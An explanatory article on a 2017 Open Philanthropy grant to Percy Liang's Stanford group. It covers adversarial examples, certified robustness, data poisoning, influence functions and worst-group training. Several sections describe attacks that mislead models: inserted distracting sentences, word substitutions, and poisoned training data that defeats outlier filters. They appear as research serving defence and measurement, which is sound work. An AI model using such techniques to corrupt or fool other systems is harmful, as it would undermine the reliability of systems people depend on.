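# Percy Liang's Stanford research on reliable and robust machine learning

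## What did Open Philanthropy fund at Stanford in 2017, and why?

In May 2017 the foundation Open Philanthropy awarded Stanford University $1,337,600 for research on AI safety by Percy Liang, a computer scientist there, and about three graduate students. AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including unintended harm. The foundation, which gives away mainly the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It made the grant because it worried about catastrophes from future AI far more capable than anything that existed in 2017. The research covered systems of the day, such as programs that sort pictures or answer questions about a paragraph, and the ways they fail.

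### Some basic ideas

Many of these programs are classifiers, such as spam filters, which assign each input to one of a fixed set of categories. Developers train a spam filter on emails that people have labelled, rather than writing its rules by hand. An algorithm adjusts the filter's parameters (its internal numbers) to lower the loss, which measures how badly the filter's answers fit the labels. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) trained a filter on 4,147 emails (the training data) and measured its accuracy on 1,035 others (the test data). They needed separate test data because a model can do well on its training data just by fitting the quirks of those emails.

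A good test score is a guide to future performance only if future inputs resemble the test data. Distribution shift occurs when the data a model receives in use differ from its training data, and Koh and Liang deliberately created a small case of it. They had records of about 20,000 diabetic patients from more than 100 American hospitals, and a model that predicted who would be readmitted within 30 days. Only 24 of the patients were children under ten, and three of those had been readmitted. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, so three of the four left in the training data were readmissions. A model trained on the remaining data made wrong predictions for many of the children in the test set.

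This problem would barely affect average accuracy. In a set of 20,000 patients, errors on all 24 children would lower it by about a tenth of a percentage point. To notice the problem, a developer has to look at a worst case, here the accuracy on the group of patients the model handles worst. Liang said in an interview with Marquart (2018), in *Transparent and Interpretable AI*, that average accuracy "is not a good interface for AI safety", and asked what anyone should do with a system that is 80 percent reliable.

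Sometimes the worst case comes from an opponent who deliberately makes a small change to an input so that a model gets it wrong. Such an input is called an adversarial example. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) used a program to add distracting sentences to paragraphs from a standard reading test. The sentences left the correct answer unchanged and did not mislead human readers. Across sixteen published models, the average F1 score, which measures how far a model's answer overlaps with the right one, fell from 75% to 36%. When they also allowed ungrammatical strings of words, the average for four of the models fell to 7%. The original 75% was an accurate average over ordinary paragraphs, but it did not measure how the models would perform against an opponent.

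### Liang's group before the grant

Liang received his doctorate from Berkeley in 2011 and in 2017 was an assistant professor at Stanford, working on machine learning and on programs that process human language. By then he had received a Sloan fellowship (2015) and the Computers and Thought Award (2016), a prize for young AI researchers, according to Stanford University's *Percy Liang*.

Liang also had an earlier safety grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The institute had run a competition for research on keeping AI "robust and beneficial". According to its *$11M AI safety research program launched*, 37 teams were to share about $7 million from Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy. Liang's share was $255,160. Kumar (2016) describes his project in *AI Researcher Percy Liang*. Liang observed that learning algorithms assume the conditions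 of use match those of training, and that they fail silently when this assumption is wrong. For example, a self-driving car might do well in most conditions and arbitrarily badly in a natural disaster. He proposed to train models for the worst of a range of possible conditions, to learn the process behind the data as well as its visible outputs, and to detect at run time when a model's assumptions no longer held, so that the system could switch to a safe fallback.

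This award partly funded the paper with the hospital records. The paper was mainly about influence functions, which estimate, without retraining the model, how its answer on one input would change if a single training example counted for slightly more or less. In the hospital case, the method identified the four remaining children as the most influential patients, each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patient. The usual check, reading the model's learned weights, had not revealed the problem because 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the one that marked a patient as a child.

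Koh and Liang showed that the same tool could do damage. They trained a network to tell dogs from fish, and it got 591 of 600 test images right. For 335 of those 591, an invisible change to one of the 1,800 training images flipped the answer.

### The terms of the award

The larger grant began with a $25,000 planning grant, which Liang received in March 2017 so that he could spend significant time on Open Philanthropy's investigation of whether to fund his group (*Stanford University — Percy Liang Planning Grant*). Funders do not usually pay applicants for the time an application takes. Daniel Dewey, the program officer who investigated the grant, explained the practice in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017). He said that the foundation's interests were "a little bit unusual" and hard to communicate, so it preferred grants that grew out of long conversations with professors and students.

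The full grant ran from July 2017 to July 2021. According to Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang*, it would provide roughly $320,000 to $350,000 a year and support about three graduate students. Liang would spend about 20% of his research time on the project, so the students would do most of the work.

The Stanford grant was much larger per project than the Future of Life Institute's awards, and steadier. In its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), Open Philanthropy noted with some surprise that many projects in that competition averaged about $60,000 a year, less than it would expect one graduate student to cost. The money had also come in one-year instalments, which made it harder for professors to plan work and hiring. A four-year commitment avoids that problem and covers most of a doctorate.

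### The four topics

Liang planned to start with some subset of four topics. His group had already published on most of them, or was about to.

Robustness to adversarial attacks meant building models that still give correct outputs on inputs like the doctored paragraphs. A model can withstand every attack tried so far and still fail against a new one, so the group went on to look for mathematical proofs that no attack of a given kind could work.

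The verification work addressed mistakes in code. When a model learns badly, the cause may be noisy data, a poor choice of model or a bug, and developers tend to suspect the bug last. In *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017) wrote their program inside Lean, software that checks every step of a mathematical proof. The developer first states as a theorem what the code should compute, then tries to prove that it does. In their toy example, a programmer might wrongly code the slope of log(1 + eˣ) as 1/(1 + eˣ). The attempted proof gets stuck on the equation 1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ), which is false in general and has the correct formula on its right-hand side.

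They then built a full system, Certigrad, for training models that contain random steps. Training uses the gradient, which shows how to adjust the parameters to lower the loss. Because of the random steps, the program can only sample gradients, and their central theorem is that these samples equal the true gradient on average. Proving it exposed two errors in a short piece of code. On a standard image model, Certigrad trained as well as Google's TensorFlow but took 7% longer for each pass through the data. The proof assumes that computers use exact real numbers, when in fact they round, and that an outside library for matrix arithmetic is correct. It also covers only the training code, so a bug-free program can still learn the wrong thing from bad data.

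The third topic was "knowing what you don't know". One version is calibration, in which a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. A stricter version has the model decline to answer unless it is certain. In *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016) point out that "don't know" is better than a wrong number when someone asks how many painkillers to take. Their system translates questions about geography into formal queries. It considers every word-to-symbol dictionary that fits the training examples and answers only when all of them give the same output. From "cities in Ohio", "cities in Iowa" and "area of Iowa", it can work out "area of Ohio" by subtracting the second from the first and adding the third. On a standard set of such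 questions, it never gave a wrong answer and produced the complete query for 59% of them. The guarantee against wrong answers holds only if the true dictionary is among those the system considers. Nobody can state the equivalent condition as neatly for a large neural network trained on photographs, let alone check it.

In related work, *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, Steinhardt and Liang (2016) showed that a developer can tell how often a model is wrong on new, unlabelled data if the input splits into three parts that are independent of one another once the true label is fixed. Each part gives separate evidence about the label, and how often the parts agree reveals how reliable they are. This works even when the new data look nothing like the training data, but it cannot detect whether the labels 0 and 1 have swapped meanings, because the unlabelled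 data would look exactly the same.

The last topic, natural language as a way to specify goals, was the furthest from what the group had published. Developers usually give a learning system its goal as a reward, a number that training increases. That works when the goal is easy to measure. Dewey gave a bank balance as an example, but added that most of what people care about is harder to measure. Liang proposed specifying goals through a dialogue between person and machine, in English or an engineered language with some of its features. An instruction such as "clear the table" is short and abstract, and the dialogue is meant to supply the details it leaves out, such as what to do with a half-full glass.

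### Why a funder worried about catastrophe paid for this

Open Philanthropy had three aims for this grant and for similar grants to leading AI researchers: a pipeline of younger researchers, progress on technical problems, and a firmer standing for AI safety as an academic field. In explaining the first aim, Dewey put the chance of AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution at more than 10% by 2036. He thought that if it came, the world would do better with an established community of experts who had spent years criticising one another's work. University departments already had people with the right skills, but they lacked professors who would supervise safety projects, students who wanted to do them and workshops where they could meet. Each of these was hard to get without the others, and funding could supply several at once. A funder can also measure the growth of a field,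 but not whether a particular grant averted a disaster.

Liang based his own case on the research. He thought his group could make progress on these topics that experiments could test, and that the general principles behind it were reasonably likely to apply to catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy conceded that their application to these risks would be much harder to evaluate. Liang also expected the work to clarify how existing research on reliable machine learning relates to the risks, which might attract more and better researchers to work on them.

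This argument is strongest on distribution shift. Dewey worried that developers would train powerful systems in a narrow range of situations and then rely on them in a fast-changing world, which is the hospital problem with much higher stakes. The argument is weaker on whether a system has the right goal. Dewey showed his audience a picture of a panda, altered to fool a neural network, and warned that this kind of fragility was "not a full picture" of misalignment, his term for AI systems that do not reliably pursue what their operators intend. A system could classify every altered image correctly, run on verified code, report its confidence accurately, and still pursue a goal that its developers had specified badly. Only the language topic addressed that problem directly.

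### Disagreements, an open agenda and the test for renewal

Open Philanthropy had its own doubts about the choice of problems. Two of its technical advisors reviewed the proposal. Both were largely positive and recommended the grant, but they disagreed with Liang, and with each other, about the value of some parts. Open Philanthropy did not name the reviewers or the disputed parts. It did say that one of its technical advisors on AI safety at the time was Jacob Steinhardt, Liang's co-author on the 2016 paper about unlabelled data, so the foundation and the group already had ties. Open Philanthropy attributed the disagreements mostly to differing intuitions about which research directions would prove useful. It could easily imagine coming round to Liang's view, as Dewey had once before on a line of research he at first doubted.

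So the foundation left the agenda open. It expected four years of discussion among Liang, its advisors, other grantees and other AI laboratories to be more useful than a list of problems chosen in advance. It planned a thorough review with Liang about every six months and informal talks about once a month.

This freedom carried a risk that Open Philanthropy had described only a month before the award. Looking back on the Future of Life Institute competition, it had grown more concerned about proposals that nominally address safety while the researchers carry on with what they would have done anyway. Three of Liang's four topics continued work that his group already had under way. The worry is smaller in his case because the institute had paid for much of that earlier work as safety research, but the overlap still makes it harder to tell what the new money changed. The foundation relied mostly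 on its judgement of Liang, and was "highly confident" that he understood and shared its interests and values.

Renewal would depend on the advisors' view of the work done, Liang's plans for the next stage, and how well the programme had brought students into the field. It did not depend on a measured reduction in catastrophic risk, which would have been an impractical condition given how hard Open Philanthropy thought that effect was to evaluate. Open Philanthropy thought the most likely reason to stop was that Liang might decide alignment research did not suit him or his students. It renewed its support in November 2021 with a grant of $1,500,000 over three years.

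## Can it be proved that no small change to an input will fool a network?

It can, at least for many inputs, if the network is small and the kind of change is precisely stated. Liang's group was one of the first two to find a method fast enough to use during training. The group wanted proofs because new attacks kept breaking defences that had passed every test. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, mention one defence that lasted five days, and seven from a single 2018 conference that were all broken by one team. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), most proposed defences had been tested incorrectly or incompletely, so it was hard to tell which progress was real.

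### Lower and upper bounds

If the best available attack fools a network on 15% of test images, the worst-case error is at least 15%. It may be much higher, because a better attack might succeed on images where this one failed, so testing with attacks gives only a lower bound. An exact search for the most damaging change to each image would give the true figure, but in early 2018 this could take hours for a single image, even on a network of a few hundred units.

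A certificate of robustness is a computed bound proving that no attack within a stated limit can change the model's answer on an input. In most of this work, the limit is the perturbation size ε, the most an attacker may change each input value, such as the brightness of a pixel. The certified error is the share of test inputs without a certificate, and the true error under attack cannot be higher.

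The easiest case is a linear classifier, which scores each class by multiplying every input value by a weight and adding up the results. Take the wrong class's score minus the right class's score, and call this the wrong class's lead. The attack succeeds if the lead rises above zero. Changing one input value by at most ε moves the lead by at most ε times the difference between the two classes' weights for that value, ignoring its sign. So, writing w₁, w₂ and so on for these differences:

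lead after attack ≤ lead before attack + ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

Say the lead is −0.5 and the differences are 2, −1 and 0.5, so the sum in brackets is 3.5. At ε = 0.1 the lead can rise to at most −0.5 + 0.35 = −0.15, which stays negative, so the input is certified. At ε = 0.2 the bound is −0.5 + 0.7 = +0.2. The bound is exact for linear classifiers, so an attacker can reach +0.2 by raising the first and third inputs by 0.2 and lowering the second by 0.2.

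### A certificate for one hidden layer

In a neural network, the effect of one pixel depends on the others, so there are no fixed weights to add up. The nearest equivalent is the gradient, which measures how fast the lead changes as each pixel changes. A simple attack computes the gradient at the original image and moves every pixel in the direction that favours the wrong class. Some early defences stopped this attack by making the gradient small at the training images. But the gradient could grow sharply a short distance away, and stronger attacks exploited that.

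*Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, January 2018) bounded the gradient over the whole region the attacker can reach. The straight line from the original image to the altered one lies inside this region, and the gradients along the line determine how fast the lead changes. The linear formula therefore still holds if the sum in brackets is replaced by the largest sum of absolute gradients anywhere in the region.

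Finding that largest sum exactly is too hard, so they loosened the problem in two stages. Their network had one hidden layer of 500 units, and its gradient depends on the image only through the slope of each unit, which lies between 0 and 1. First, they let every slope take any value in that range, even if no image produces that combination of slopes. They also rewrote each absolute value |a| as the largest value of t × a for t between −1 and 1. They then had to choose the slopes and t's that maximise a sum of products. This resembles MAXCUT, the problem of dividing the points of a graph into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. No known algorithm solves MAXCUT exactly in reasonable time on large graphs.

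MAXCUT has a well-known relaxation, an easier problem whose answer bounds the answer to the original. It replaces each number between −1 and 1 with an arrow of length at most 1 in many dimensions, and each product of two numbers with the dot product of two arrows. Ordinary numbers are the special case where the arrows all lie on one line, so the maximum over arrows is at least as large as the maximum over numbers. The new problem is a semidefinite program, a type that standard software can solve. It involves only the network's weights, so Raghunathan and colleagues had to solve it only once for each of the 45 pairs of digits, which took about ten minutes a pair. To certify an image, they then only had to check that every wrong class scored far enough below the right one.

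This bound was too loose to be useful on ordinary networks. The researchers therefore made it part of the training loss, so that training would produce networks for which the bound is tight. Solving a semidefinite program at every training step would be too slow, so they used its dual, a minimisation problem in other variables. Any candidate solution to the dual, even a poor one, gives a valid upper bound. Training adjusts the dual variables together with the network's weights, and so produces a certificate with almost no extra computation.

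Upper bounds are also safer to train on than attacks. A network trained against one attack can lower its loss by moving to parameters where that attack fails, even if other attacks would succeed. A loose upper bound overstates the worst-case loss, so training tends to avoid parameters where the bound is loose.

They tested the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.1 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The network misread 4.2% of unaltered digits. A strong attack raised the error to about 15%, and the certificate guaranteed that no attack within ε could raise it above 35%. For about a fifth of the digits, nobody could say whether an attack existed. A network of the same size trained directly against the attack had only 11% error under it, but it had no useful certificate.

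Zico Kolter and Eric Wong developed a rival method at the same time. It used linear programs, which are simpler than semidefinite ones, and solved a separate one for every image. It gave a certified error of 26% on the same architecture. Each method's bound was almost worthless on the network trained for the other. The semidefinite bound left 93% of digits uncertified on Kolter and Wong's network, and the linear bound left 99% uncertified on the Stanford one. Kolter and Wong's method was the more practical one at this point. It also extended to deeper networks, and a four-layer network trained with it had a certified error of only 5.7%.

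### Many layers, and networks trained by other means

A certificate that works only on networks trained for it is of no use for checking anyone else's network. The same three researchers addressed this in November 2018 with a new relaxation. It starts from the ReLU, the most common type of hidden unit, which outputs its input x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Raghunathan and colleagues replaced this rule with three conditions on the output z:

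z(z − x) = 0, z ≥ x, z ≥ 0

The first condition makes z equal to either 0 or x, and the other two make it the larger of the two values. If x is 3, z must be 3, and if x is −2, z must be 0. The conditions contain nothing more complicated than a product of two variables, so replacing numbers with arrows works again, for any number of layers.

The new relaxation, a semidefinite program, also accounts for how units depend on one another. In an example from the paper, two inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between −ε and ε. One unit receives x₁ + x₂, the other receives x₁ − x₂, and the sum of their outputs can be at most 2ε. A linear program treats each unit separately and lets its output rise above the true value, up to a straight line that joins the unit's outputs at its lowest and highest possible inputs. When both units receive ε, each may then output 1.5ε instead of ε, so the bound is 3ε. The semidefinite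 program tracks the products between units and gives a bound of about 2.4ε. For random networks with n inputs and n hidden units, the linear bound grows in proportion to n² and the semidefinite bound no faster than n^1.5, so the gap widens as networks get larger.

The table gives the results for 1,000 MNIST digits at ε = 0.1. Every figure except the error under attack is a certified error.

| Network | Error under attack | January 2018 bound | Linear-programming bound | November 2018 bound |
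|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, trained on the January bound | 15% | 35% | 97% | 20% |
| Two layers, trained by Kolter and Wong's method | 18% | 93% | 22% | 20% |
| Four layers, trained only against attacks | 9% | does not apply | 100% | 18% |

The last row matters most because nobody had trained that network with any certificate in mind. The linear program certified no digits on it, while the new method certified 82%. Many of the remaining digits may really be vulnerable, because the right answer's average lead under attack was only 1.2 on them, compared with 4.5 on the certified digits.

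The method was slow, taking about 25 minutes per digit on a four-core processor, or about 17 days for 1,000 digits. The group could not run it on convolutional networks, the standard design for images, because the semidefinite programs became too large for existing software. Exact search was also improving. Tjeng and Tedrake, working at the same time, reached certified errors of 4.4% and 7.2% on convolutional networks for the same digits. On the first network in the table, however, their certified error was 30%, worse than the semidefinite method's 20%.

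### Words, unlabelled images, poisoned data and code

The group also applied worst-case guarantees to several other problems. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) considers an attacker who can replace every word of a film review with a similar one. The median review then has 10³¹ possible versions. One ordinary model changed its verdict when "found" became "discovered" in "I've finally found a movie worse than". Treating all similar words as identical fails because chains of near-synonyms put 19,122 words into a single group that includes both "good" and "terrible".

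They used interval bound propagation, which takes less computation. A network represents each word as a list of numbers, so the permitted substitutes for a word define a range for each number. The method passes these ranges through the network one layer at a time. For example, if one value lies between 1 and 2 and another between 0 and 3, their sum lies between 1 and 5. The final ranges give an upper bound on the loss, and training lowers that bound. The best model had 25.0% error under attack and a certified error of 25.8%, so the two bounds were almost equal. An ordinary model of the same design had 92% error under the same attack. Training with interval bound propagation raised the error on unaltered reviews from 11% to 19%. Certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds, whereas attacking them took over three hours.

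*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) extended word-substitution certificates to BERT, a much larger language model from Google. Its method, randomized smoothing, needs only the model's outputs. It makes many copies of a text with random substitutions, takes the model's most common answer across them, and uses the vote counts to show that no permitted substitution could change that answer.

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, used smoothing on images, with random noise in place of random words. They wanted to reduce the labelled data that robust training needs. Robustness requires a model's answer to stay the same when an input changes slightly, and a developer can train for that without knowing the right answer. So they trained an ordinary model on the 50,000 labelled pictures of CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten categories, and had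 it guess labels for 500,000 more. They then trained a robust model on all of them. At ε = 8/255, which barely changes an image, the robust model still failed on 37.5% of images under the strongest attack, against 44.6% for the best earlier method. Certified error at the much smaller ε of 2/255 fell from 41.4% to 36.2%. In a similar experiment with photographs of house numbers, using true labels instead of guessed ones improved results by less than one percentage point.

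An attacker may also tamper with the training data. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017), Steinhardt, Koh and Liang studied a defender who discards outliers and then trains a simple classifier on the rest. For any model, the attacker does the most damage by putting all the poisoned data at the permitted point where the model's loss is highest. Their algorithm alternates between finding that point and adjusting the model, which produces an upper bound on the damage and an actual attack. The bound is approximate because it assumes that training and test error are close and that removing outliers does little harm to the clean data.

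They first assumed, unrealistically, that the defender knew the true centre of each class. Even after an attacker added poisoned examples equal to 30% of the clean data, the certified error was at most 7% for telling the digit 1 from 7, and 10% for telling dogs from fish. Film reviews were much easier to attack, and 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. A realistic defender has to estimate the centres from the poisoned data. On the digits, 30% poison then shifted the centres enough to get past the filter and cause 40% error. A year later, *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) reported further attacks that defeat this kind of filtering. The certificates do not cover neural networks, because the mathematics requires a loss with no false minima where training could get stuck.

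Selsam and colleagues built Certigrad, the training program with a machine-checked proof, by starting with a placeholder that returned zero and using the steps where the proof failed to work out what the code had to do. Such a proof can be trusted only if its assumptions are sound. If a developer assumes that x/x = 1 and forgets to exclude x = 0, they can prove that 0 = 1, and then that any program is correct. The first draft of Certigrad left out some conditions like this, but the team later added them without having to change the code.

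Raghunathan and colleagues compared their work to program verification. No general method can verify every program, but people can write programs suited to verification. They argued that developers can likewise train networks suited to verification.

### How far certification reaches now

The main objection to these certificates is that real attackers need not stay within the limit. They can put a sticker on a road sign or rephrase a sentence, and no value of ε describes such changes. The word-substitution certificates do not cover the added sentences that Jia and Liang used to mislead reading programs in 2017. Raghunathan and colleagues accepted the objection, but replied that even the simple problem remained unsolved and that the mathematics would be a useful building block for harder ones. The later work on words partly supports them, since the same approach carried over from pixels to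 text, although in every case someone first had to specify exactly what the attacker may do.

The other objection is that the networks used to test verification programs are far smaller than leading language models, which have many billions of parameters. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call the verification of neural networks an open problem. Thirteen programs competed in July 2026 to prove properties of networks or find counterexamples. The largest network, a 2014 design for classifying images, had 138 million parameters, but some of its tasks let the attacker change only a single pixel. The benchmark for vision transformers, which share their basic design with today's language models, used networks of only about 70,000 parameters. Its designers had cut the number of layers to two or three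 to make verification feasible, and set ε at 1/255. The sentence classifier had about 4,000 parameters.

The competition also shows which techniques lasted. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses graphics processors to compute linear bounds quickly. Where these are too loose, it splits the problem into cases, such as a unit being on or off, and bounds each case separately. No team's description of its program mentions semidefinite relaxations. The group's broader idea of training on a relaxed upper bound has done better than its semidefinite relaxation, and some of the competition's networks were trained that way. Certification is most practical for small networks with few inputs, and some of these do safety-critical work. One benchmark concerns aircraft collisions and has five inputs and 13,000 parameters.

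Size is only one reason chatbots are hard to certify. Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Position* (2025) that security research on language models now deals with problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate than earlier ones, and that even robustness to small changes remains "largely unsolved". A certificate requires exact definitions of what the attacker may change and what counts as a wrong answer. For digits, ε limits the changes and the label determines whether the answer is wrong. But someone trying to get dangerous instructions from a chatbot can type anything, and people may disagree about whether a reply is harmful.

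## Why do models fail on data unlike their training data, and what helps?

Models often fail on new data because they have learned patterns from their training data that don't hold elsewhere. Giving more weight to rare groups during training can help a lot when developers know which groups are at risk. For data from a new hospital or camera, none of the special training methods that Liang's group tested was reliably better than ordinary training. Developers also need to know where an error came from before they try to fix it.

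### Tracing an error to its source

Retraining a model without each training example in turn would show which examples led to an error, but for 20,000 patients that means training 20,000 models. The formula for influence functions in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* needs only one:

change in test loss after removing example z ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(test) · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Here n is the number of training examples. ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on example z, which measures how that loss changes as the parameters change, and ∇L(test) is the gradient for the test example. The Hessian, H, measures how sharply the average training loss curves upwards around the trained parameters. For a model with one parameter, 100 training examples, gradients of 2 and 3, and a curvature of 4, removing z would raise the test loss by about (1/100) × 2 × 3 / 4 = 0.015, so z was helping. With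 a higher curvature the effect would be smaller, because the other examples would keep the parameter closer to its current value.

The formula assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. This is true of logistic regression, the simple model that Koh and Liang used in their hospital experiment. Four children were left in the training data, three of whom had been readmitted. When the model was wrong about a child in the test set, the formula correctly estimated that the three readmitted children had pushed the model towards the wrong answer and the fourth had pushed it towards the right one. A variant of the formula, which estimates the effect of changing an example's features, showed that the feature marking a patient as a child accounted for much of the influence.

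Neural networks break both assumptions. Koh and Liang still found a correlation of 0.86 between estimated and actual changes on a network with about 2,600 parameters, but the estimates are much less accurate for larger networks. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020), Basu, Pope and Feizi tested networks of several sizes on handwritten digits. For the test digit with the highest loss, the correlation was 0.95 on a network as small as Koh and Liang's and 0.24 on ResNet-50, a standard image network with about 25 million parameters. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, it was below 0.15.

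Part of the problem is the retraining used to check the influence estimates. When Basu and colleagues trained their ImageNet model for longer, without removing any data, the loss on one test image changed by 0.68, which could easily hide the effect of a single training image. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) found in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that most of the mismatch has causes like this. A retrained network may start from different random values or train for longer, and either can change its predictions more than removing the example does. They showed that the estimates instead closely match the effect of removing an example while keeping the model's parameters and other predictions close to their original values.

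Influence estimates are still useful for finding bad data. Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the labels in their spam data and used influence estimates to decide which emails a person should check first. This repaired the data with fewer checks than starting with the emails that had the highest loss.

Researchers now apply influence functions to language models, where it is less clear what the scores measure. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models, one on a full training set and one on the same set without the sentences that had a given property, such as a fact or a grammatical pattern. They compared the models to confirm that those sentences had taught the first model the property, then checked whether influence functions would find them. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average but did not always have the property. They also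 cite earlier work on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases. Influence functions are a good way to find suspicious examples, but a high score does not prove that an example caused a model's error.

### Training for the worst group

Once developers know which examples a model handles badly, they can change how they train it. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied spurious correlations, which are patterns that predict the label in most training data but do not always hold. They built a dataset called Waterbirds by pasting photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto backgrounds of water or land. Most birds of each type appear on the matching background, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

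Standard training chooses the model with the lowest average loss on the training data. On Waterbirds, a model trained this way averaged 97.3% accuracy but only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. A model can score well on average by using the background to classify the bird.

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, replaces the average with the worst group. It looks for the parameters θ that solve:

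minimise over θ the largest, over all groups g, of the average loss on group g

Recomputing every group's loss at each step would be slow, so the algorithm keeps a running weight for each group. After drawing a training example, it multiplies the weight of that example's group by exp(step size × loss) and rescales all the weights to sum to 1. It then adjusts the model's parameters as usual, but scales the adjustment by the group's new weight.

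Suppose two groups have weights (0.5, 0.5), the step size is 1, and an example from the second group has a loss of 1. The second weight becomes 0.5 × 2.72 = 1.36, the total is now 1.86, and rescaling gives (0.27, 0.73). The example therefore counts for 0.73 in the parameter update instead of 0.5. If the group's losses stay high, its weight keeps growing. This method takes less than 5% more time than standard training.

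With ordinary settings, however, the method did little on two of the three datasets. On CelebA, the task was to tell blond hair from dark in photographs of celebrities, and blond men were the rarest group. Worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with either kind of training. On MultiNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, worst-group accuracy rose only from 65.7% to 66.4%. On Waterbirds, it rose from 60.0% to 76.9%.

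This happens because these networks are large enough to memorise their training data. Once a network gets every training example right, its training loss is close to zero even on the worst group, so Group DRO has almost nothing left to reduce. But memorising the 56 training pictures of waterbirds on land does not teach a network to recognise new ones.

Sagawa and colleagues prevented memorisation with a penalty on large weights, up to 10,000 times the usual strength. The network could then no longer fit every training example, and standard training produced low accuracy on the rare groups. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 37.8% with standard training and 86.7% with Group DRO. On Waterbirds the figures were 21.3% and 84.6%, and standard training did much worse on the worst group with the penalty than without it. Stopping training early had a similar effect, and it also worked on MultiNLI,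 where the penalty did not.

Small groups also tend to have a larger gap between training and test accuracy. Adding a term proportional to 1/√(group size) to each group's loss gives small groups more weight in training, which raised the Waterbirds figure from 84.6% to 90.5%.

### Do simpler methods work as well?

An obvious alternative is to draw examples from every group equally often, so that the model sees more examples from rare groups. Sagawa and colleagues compared this method with the other two after a wider search for good settings. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

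| Dataset | Standard training | Equal sampling of groups | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

On the two image datasets, equal sampling captured most of the gain. On MultiNLI it did worse than standard training, apparently because it emphasized one rare group so much that performance on others fell. Unlike fixed sampling rates, Group DRO's weights adjust during training to how hard each group is. Sagawa and colleagues also constructed a case with two data points in which Group DRO's solution had a worst loss of 0.6, while every fixed weighting led to 1.0. Group DRO did reduce average accuracy, from 97.0% to 93.5% on Waterbirds.

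Later work found a method that needs even less computation. In 2022 Polina Kirichenko, Pavel Izmailov and Andrew Gordon Wilson argued that it is enough to retrain a network's last layer, which turns the features from earlier layers into an answer. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports a score of 92.3% for this method on the worst Waterbirds group and 91.6% for Group DRO, which is effectively a tie. This suggests that ordinary training already teaches a network to recognise the bird, but that its last layer relies too much on the background.

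Retraining the last layer also requires group labels only for a separate validation set, whereas group DRO requires one for every training example. With either method, developers have to suspect a spurious correlation, such as one with backgrounds, before they know which groups to label.

### Real changes in data

Waterbirds is artificial, and a method that works on its pasted backgrounds may not work on images from a hospital's new scanner. In December 2020, Liang's group and collaborators in fields such as ecology and medicine released WILDS, a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) describes two kinds of shift. In the first, the test data come from places or sources absent from training, such as a new hospital. In the second, the model has seen every group in training but must do well on the rarest. Several of the datasets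 combine the two.

The harm from a shift is hard to measure because a model may score lower on new data just because that data is harder. For example, one dataset tests whether models trained on pictures of European wheat fields can find the heads of wheat in pictures from other continents. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, which makes the heads harder to pick out. To account for this, Koh and colleagues kept the test pictures the same and trained a second model on a mixture that included the test regions. It scored 63.3%, against 49.6% for the model trained only on Europe, so about 14 points of the loss came from the shift.

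This kind of comparison needs plenty of labelled data from the new setting, which often does not exist. For Camelyon17, which contains small image patches from tissue slides at five hospitals, the comparison is with held-out patches from the training hospitals. Models trained in the standard way detected tumours with 93.2% accuracy on those patches and 70.3% on patches from a new hospital. The drop is probably due in large part to differences in how hospitals stain their slides. Accuracy at the new hospital also varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points.

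In iWildCam, a model identifies 182 animal species in photographs from automatic cameras. Its F1 score, averaged over species so that rare animals count as much as common ones, fell from 47.0 to 31.0 on cameras in new places. In CivilComments, a model classifies online comments as toxic or not. Its accuracy was 92.2% on average but 56.0% on the group where it did worst. The groups depend on whether a comment is toxic and which religion, race, gender or other identity it mentions. This gap is between groups within one test set, so it is not directly comparable with the drop between hospitals.

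Shifts can also compound one another. In a dataset of satellite images, accuracy differed between world regions only when the test images came from later years than the training images.

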